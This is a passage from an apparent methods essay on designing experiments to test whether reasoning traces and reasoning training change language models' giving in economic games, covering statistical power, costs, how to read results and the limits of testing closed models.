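Running each prompt more times reduces the noise from variation between runs, but not from variation between prompts. To detect an average effect of 5 points with 80 per cent power, an experiment with 200 prompts needs 13 runs of each, or 2,600 runs per arm. With 100 prompts it needs 54 runs of each, or 5,400 per arm, and with 70 prompts no number of runs would be enough.

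Some recent studies calculate their uncertainty this way. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, resamples whole scenarios, and Khaleti and colleagues resample families of related bidding problems. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, simulated new choices for the same gambles to test whether their two groups of models were distinct. Their result (*p* < 0.001) rules out chance in the sampling of answers, but it doesn't show that the groups would differ on other gambles, and all of theirs came from three base pairs.

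Models also cluster by family, so an experiment on one family can show what reasoning training did to that family, but a general claim needs several. Liu and colleagues gave the SFT and later checkpoints of seven families the same records of past public goods games. Seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points at SFT and 22 at the later stage when the prompt said the game would probably continue, and by 16 and 12 points when it said this was the final round. Between the two stages, the effect of the records therefore changed by about −5.7 points in the continuing game and +3.7 in the final round, a difference of −9.4. The interval from resampling families, −24.3 to +2.5, includes zero, so seven families were too few to settle whether the difference is real, even with thousands of decisions.

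The experiment would cross two models, two wordings and five kinds of text before the answer (none, the model's own trace, the other model's trace, filler and irrelevant reasoning), giving 20 arms. At 2,600 runs each, that is 52,000 decisions. Khaleti and colleagues paid between 0.19 and 0.75 cents for each decision with 768 tokens of reasoning, using models of similar size. At those rates the experiment would cost between about $100 and $390, or several times that if the traces ran to thousands of tokens. Training a matched pair of models would cost extra, and so would detecting an interaction of 5 points, which needs more runs.

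### Reading the results

With 20 arms, at least one comparison will probably look significant by chance, so the researcher should name the main comparisons in advance. They should also decide how small an effect has to be to count as negligible, because an interval from −14 to +14 points doesn't show that a trace has no effect.

| Result | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| The trained model gives less in every arm, and traces change nothing | Training changed the choices, and no trace is needed |
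| Both models give less after their own traces but not after filler | The content of the trace matters |
| Filler or irrelevant text lowers giving as much as a trace does | Length or format is the cause, and the arguments are not |
| A trace lowers giving only in the trained model | Training and trace work together, through what the model writes or how it responds |
| The gap between the models closes when both read the same traces | Training changed what the model writes |
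| The gap remains when both read the same traces | Training changed how the model responds to the same text |
| A trace lowers giving only under the game wording | The wording brings out the argument for keeping |
| The request to reason lowers giving even without a trace | The instruction is the cause |
| γ rises and the point of indifference stays put | The model became more consistent, not more selfish |
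| The effect appears with only one readout | The effect may come from the measurement |

Real results will probably combine several of these rows. For instance, a trace might lower giving by 10 points in the story and 30 in the game. That would suggest that the trace lowers giving with either wording and that the game wording strengthens the effect.

### What remains possible with closed models

Researchers can't run most of these arms on a closed model. They can't put filler or another model's trace into a hidden reasoning block, can't obtain the checkpoint from before reasoning training, and often can't see answer probabilities. Some developers also return only a summary of the trace.

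Switching thinking on or off is also an imperfect test of explicit reasoning. Madur compared instant and thinking modes on 100 moral scenarios in five models, three of them closed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had no "off" setting, so it was compared at minimal and low thinking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't offer the minimal setting. Anthropic's interface didn't allow a temperature of zero with thinking on. In thinking mode, average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B.

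The majority verdict changed between thinking modes in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen. Claude wrote so little that its figure is weak evidence of how a long trace would affect verdicts. The larger figures may include some noise, because each majority came from only three replies. Comparing two batches of replies from the same mode would show how many verdicts change by chance.

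A researcher who keeps the prompt and readout fixed, alternates between the two settings, and samples enough prompts can still make the narrower claim that switching a named product from one setting to the other changed its choices by a certain amount in the month of testing. Game and story versions of the prompts can show whether that change depends on the wording, and varying the price can show whether the point of indifference moved. These tests would not show whether the change came from the arguments in the trace, the trace's length, or habits that training attached to each setting. A comparison of two closed products would have the same limitation.
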